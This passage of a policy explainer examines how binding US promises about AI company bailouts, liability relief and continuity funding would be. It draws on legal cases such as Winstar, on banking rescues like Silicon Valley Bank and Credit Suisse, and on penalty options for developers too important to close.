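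Accounts differ on who would get liability relief. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying a Bloomberg report, says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. The second version would be a clearer change of direction, because a month earlier the same task force had warned AI developers of consequences if they did not report and deal with incidents.

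In either version, the recommendation concerns penalties from regulators. It does not stop a patient from suing a hacked hospital, or the hospital from suing a developer. As a recommendation, it does not change the law or bind courts. Fines normally go to the government, so waiving them takes nothing from victims and could leave a struggling company with more money for compensation. But victims could be worse off if regulators investigate less, because official findings often help people prove their claims. If the promise brings in more reports, insurers would have better data for setting premiums.

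A legislative framework that the White House published in March could matter much more. It asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. States would keep their general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud, and the limits of the developers' protection are unclear. If Congress extended that protection to damages, a person injured by a criminal's misuse of a model might have nobody to sue except the criminal. The insurers and the developers' pool in the example would owe nothing for such an attack, unless the law creating them required payment whoever was at fault.

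## What makes a funding promise binding

The White House's recommendation on cyberattacks does not bind a court, and American politicians' promises about money for AI companies are no more binding. A promise about public money can take five main forms, which differ in who can cancel them and what people who relied on them can claim.

| Form | Who can cancel it | Does it release money? | What someone who relied on it can claim |
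|---|---|---|---|
| Official's statement | The official or a successor | No | Usually nothing |
| Resolution of one chamber of Congress | The same chamber | No | Nothing |
| Statute that orders payment | A later Congress | Only if it also provides the money | Usually the sum already due |
| Appropriation | A later Congress, until an agency commits the money | Yes, for its stated purpose | Usually nothing |
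| Contract | A later Congress, at a price | Only if the official had authority to sign | Damages |

### Why officials need Congress to pay

Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law that lets officials spend public money for a stated purpose. An official who knowingly promises money that Congress has not provided can go to prison for up to two years under the Antideficiency Act.

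Courts strictly apply the rule that the federal government can pay out only money Congress has authorised. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing it. The employee gave him an outdated limit, and Richmond lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the bad advice did not entitle him to money Congress had not authorised. A lender that relied on a White House adviser's post about AI would probably lose for the same reason.

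However, Congress can provide money indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service explains that large banks fund the Financial Stability Oversight Council through a standing charge, so the council does not depend on yearly appropriations. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's standing source of funding. Congress could set up a permanent fund for AI continuity in the same way.

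Officials can also use money that Congress provided for something else. In September 2008 the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, created to support the dollar, to guarantee money market funds. Within weeks, Congress banned the Treasury from using it that way again. In March 2020, when investors were again pulling out of money market funds, Congress suspended the ban until the end of the year. A law against providing support is therefore stronger than a statement that none will be provided, but Congress can lift it within days in a crisis.

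A government's promise not to pay is also hard to enforce in court. Someone the government has promised to pay can sue if it doesn't, but usually nobody can sue when it pays after promising not to, because courts rarely let taxpayers challenge federal spending.

A statute can create a debt even when Congress provides no money for it. Congress wrote in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 that the government "shall pay" part of some health insurers' losses, but later blocked the funds. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government still owed the money, about $12 billion, because Congress had never repealed the promise. A permanent appropriation for court judgments covers such debts. An AI compensation law should therefore state who "shall" receive what, so that victims do not depend on a later vote.

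### The Winstar cases

The savings-bank crisis of the 1980s shows what a contract adds. Regulators lacked the money to close all the insolvent savings banks, so they persuaded healthier ones to take them over. In 1981 Glendale Federal, with a net worth of $277 million, agreed to absorb a Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. The combined bank would have been insolvent by $457 million, but regulators let it count the Florida bank's shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over decades.

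In 1989 Congress sharply restricted the use of this goodwill as capital. Many banks suddenly fell below their capital requirements, and regulators seized some of them. Glendale survived by raising private money. It and two other banks, including Winstar, sued the government.

In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled for the banks. The government had argued that one Congress cannot restrict the next. The main opinion accepted that Congress was free to change the rules, but held that the government had promised to bear the cost to these banks if it did, and therefore owed them damages.

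Glendale won $381 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law. Damages that arrive so late cannot keep a hospital's software running, so a continuity contract would need cash in a trust as well as a right to sue.

The same legal strength would be a drawback in a contract for solvency support. If one administration promised to buy a developer's shares in a crisis, a later Congress that considered the deal a bailout might have to pay to get out of it.

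### What the promises about AI are worth

Sacks's statement that there would be "no federal bailout" is in the weakest category. He was an adviser with no authority over the Treasury's money, and a successor could disagree. Quartz described opposition to a bailout as a "red line" for the White House, which signals political intent but does not remove any official's power to lend. A refusal by Treasury Secretary Bessent would have more practical force, because the Federal Reserve needs his approval for emergency lending outside banking. But it would last only until he left office or changed his mind.

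Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced the House resolution with 11 other Democrats on 29 October 2026, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the House has acted on it since. The resolution will expire with the current Congress on 3 January, and Casar wants a vote early in the next one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the new House, easily enough to pass it.

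Even then, the resolution would only express the House's opinion. Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that it would leave existing laws on financial assistance and bankruptcy unchanged. Schiff's planned resolution would likewise express only the Senate's opinion, and whether he has introduced it is unconfirmed.

The wording of Casar's draft also leaves gaps. The House would oppose rescuing "insolvent" AI companies through emergency Federal Reserve lending, the Exchange Stabilization Fund, new capital or debt guarantees. An official could lend to a developer a week before it ran out of cash and claim to have respected that position. The draft's title is broader, rejecting "exceptional regulatory support" as well as money for companies "facing insolvency". Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled this summer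 that some data-centre debt would be exempt from key regulations, and the title might cover that exemption.

The draft is least clear about continuity funding. In one clause, the sponsors oppose special federal help to sustain an insolvent AI company's operations. Read literally, this would rule out a public loan to keep hospital software running during a bankruptcy. But in the next clause they oppose only money meant to prevent an orderly resolution or bankruptcy, and they also want bankruptcies to support consumers. If they want the refusal to hold in a crisis, they should say plainly that such a loan is acceptable.

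A statute could remove the powers that the resolution lists. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and President Trump could veto the statute. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. But some conservatives also oppose a rescue. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) urges Republicans to adopt the same rule, so a narrow ban might attract enough Republican votes.

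### Choosing the trigger

A binding promise to pay also needs a trigger that works. Designers can base the trigger on a company's accounts, on market prices or on an event such as a missed payment. The table gives an AI example of how each could fail.

| Trigger | Too early | Too late | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts: a large loss or too little capital | Anthropic reports a huge loss that uses no cash | A developer goes bankrupt before it publishes its quarterly accounts | Friendly suppliers postpone their bills until after the reporting date |
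| Market: a fall in the share price | Anthropic's shares fall more than 20% just after it raises $81.3 billion | OpenAI, which is private, gets a new valuation only when it sells shares | OpenAI sells a few shares to a supplier at a high price |
| Event: a missed payment | A developer with plenty of cash withholds rent because a data centre is late | The cash has already gone | A landlord that the developer partly owns waives the rent |

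Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 illustrate the first problem. Townhall reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Most of the loss was a non-cash charge related to shares Anthropic had promised to investors, and the operating loss was only $693 million. Such charges often grow when a company becomes more valuable, so a trigger based on net losses could fire because the developer was doing well.

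A company's accounts can also look healthy until just before it fails. Silicon Valley Bank reported capital of about 12% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, well above the required 7%. That figure excluded about $15 billion of losses on bonds that the bank planned to hold until they matured. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Market prices are more current, but the promised support can distort them. Suppose a developer's shares are worth 40 without support and 70 with it, and the state pays if the price falls below 50. If investors expect the money, the price is 70 and the state does not pay. If they expect no money, the price falls to 40 and the state pays, so neither expectation can be correct. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), by Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott, found that prices can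 become less informative when officials act on them.

Someone also has to certify that the conditions for payment have been met. Making payment automatic prevents officials from delaying it or doing favours, but any mistake in the formula carries through to the payment. Officials with discretion can correct such mistakes, but they can also avoid making a decision. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under the federal terrorism insurance law. The insured losses were probably too small for a federal payment, but businesses whose cover depended on certification did not know whether it applied.

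For continuity money, a cash test with a limited veto seems best. An auditor chosen by the regulator could check every week whether the developer had enough cash for 90 days of essential services. If it did not, the trustee would pay unless an official objected in writing within 48 hours. The test would take effect before the developer missed a payment, and weekly checks would make the figures hard to manipulate. For compensation, an independent panel could have a fixed deadline, and emergency payments to victims would start automatically if the panel missed it.

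The AI companies that signed the September accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and their independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). These auditors will check safety controls, but a funding trigger would need auditors who also had access to the companies' bank accounts.

### How similar promises held up in banking

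Regulators were able to protect Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors under existing law. The FDIC normally has to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which often leaves large depositors with losses. But Congress had allowed an exception for systemic risk. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend it by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. They used it on 12 March 2023 for Silicon Valley Bank, and also for Signature Bank, which failed that day.

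The ten largest deposit accounts at Silicon Valley Bank held $13.3 billion. The FDIC later estimated that protecting uninsured depositors there and at Signature Bank had cost $16.3 billion, which it set out to recover from about 110 large banking groups. Shareholders and bondholders were not protected. Officials therefore kept their promise not to bail out investors but broke it for uninsured depositors, even though the exception required three separate authorities to agree. Congress should expect officials to keep only part of any AI bailout ban that has an emergency exception.

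Credit Suisse is a harder test, because Swiss officials had prepared an alternative to public support. Their plan would have wiped out the shareholders and converted bonds into new equity. On 19 March 2023 they instead arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion Swiss francs. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed 100 billion francs of central-bank loans. UBS gave up both guarantees in August, and they cost taxpayers nothing. The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that carrying out the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative.

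Swiss regulators also cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds that were meant to absorb losses, although shareholders still received 3 billion francs. Around 3,000 investors sued. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the cancellation was unlawful, partly because the bank still met its capital requirements and the trigger in the bond contracts had not occurred. The regulator and UBS appealed, and it is unconfirmed whether the Federal Supreme Court has ruled. The bank's immediate problem was a lack of cash, and an AI developer is also more likely to run short of cash than capital. A developer's loss-absorbing debt should therefore be triggered by a shortage of cash, so that officials do not have to argue afterwards about the developer's capital.

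Market prices also indicate whether lenders believe a refusal to rescue a company. If lenders expect a rescue, they accept lower interest, and the company's saving is an implicit subsidy. The IMF estimated in 2014 that this subsidy was worth $15 billion to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks in 2011–12, and $90 billion to $300 billion to those in the euro area. The ranges are wide because different methods give very different estimates.

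The FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021) examined whether a decade of reforms had reduced the subsidy. It found that investors and rating agencies expected less public support than before, but that large banks still had some advantage. Other economic changes during that decade may explain part of the decline. The evaluation came before the rescues of 2023, which may have revived some expectations of public support.

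If an AI data-centre company has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did, they need about three percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they think the state would rescue the company half the time, they need only 1.5 points. On $100 billion of debt, roughly what suppliers had borrowed for OpenAI's benefit by early 2026, that would save $1.5 billion a year.

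The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default suggests that lenders do not expect a rescue of every important supplier. Horowitz, citing Reuters, reports that this insurance cost 1,314 basis points (13.14% of the insured amount) a year. If lenders would lose 60% of what they are owed in a default, this price implies about a 22% chance each year of a default without a rescue. Lenders may still expect help for OpenAI or Nvidia. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has estimated an implicit subsidy for those two companies.

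### Penalties for a company that must keep running

A government that promises continuity money will attach duties to it, such as keeping cash in a trust and protecting the model weights. A developer may ignore these duties if the only penalty is closure, because officials would not want to cut off its customers. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators need a series of increasingly severe penalties, starting with ones they would readily use.

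In 2005, American prosecutors had to decide how to punish the accounting firm KPMG without risking its collapse. Arthur Andersen's conviction three years earlier had helped destroy that firm, leaving only four large firms to audit most big companies. KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it paid $456 million, gave up parts of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. KPMG's clients kept their auditor, but its partners could see that prosecutors were reluctant to lose another large firm.

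Fines are the obvious first step, but a cash fine can push a struggling developer closer to insolvency. In 1981, law professor John Coffee proposed that companies pay fines in new shares instead. A fine of 1% of OpenAI's shares would be worth about $12.5 billion at its latest valuation. It would cost the company no cash, and the existing owners would bear the loss. The penalty would weaken as the shares became worthless, so regulators would have to use it early.

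Regulators can also stop a company from growing. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at about $1.95 trillion. The cap lasted until June 2025, and customers could use their accounts throughout. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a cap on the computing it uses for training. Because serving customers takes only a minority of Anthropic's computing, a regulator could restrict much of the rest without interrupting service to a customer such as a hospital. Cloud suppliers could help enforce the cap, but American officials have no clear power to impose one.

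According to Lau and colleagues, the policy roadmap of the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would let the government halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. A threat to block a new model is easier to carry out than a threat to withdraw one that essential services already use.

A milder penalty is for federal agencies to bar a company from new contracts, usually for up to three years, while existing ones continue. Agencies can make exceptions, however, and would be tempted to if no rival could do the work. The threat is strongest when they have already tested a second supplier.

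Replacing managers punishes those responsible without interrupting the service. Bank regulators can remove executives for serious misconduct, and Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors when the Federal Reserve limited its growth. No comparable law covers AI developers. The White House's intervention at Nvidia was informal and restored a chief executive who had resigned. Horowitz cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board, but the Act's main powers concern supplies and finance, not the choice of directors. Congress would need to define the misconduct that justifies removal and let executives appeal to a court, so that presidents could not use the power to reward friends.

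If lesser penalties fail, officials can ask a court to transfer control to an administrator, as in British special administration. The owners could then lose the company while its customers keep the service. An American version would need a new law and money for running costs. With both, the threat of a transfer would be credible even against a developer too important to close.
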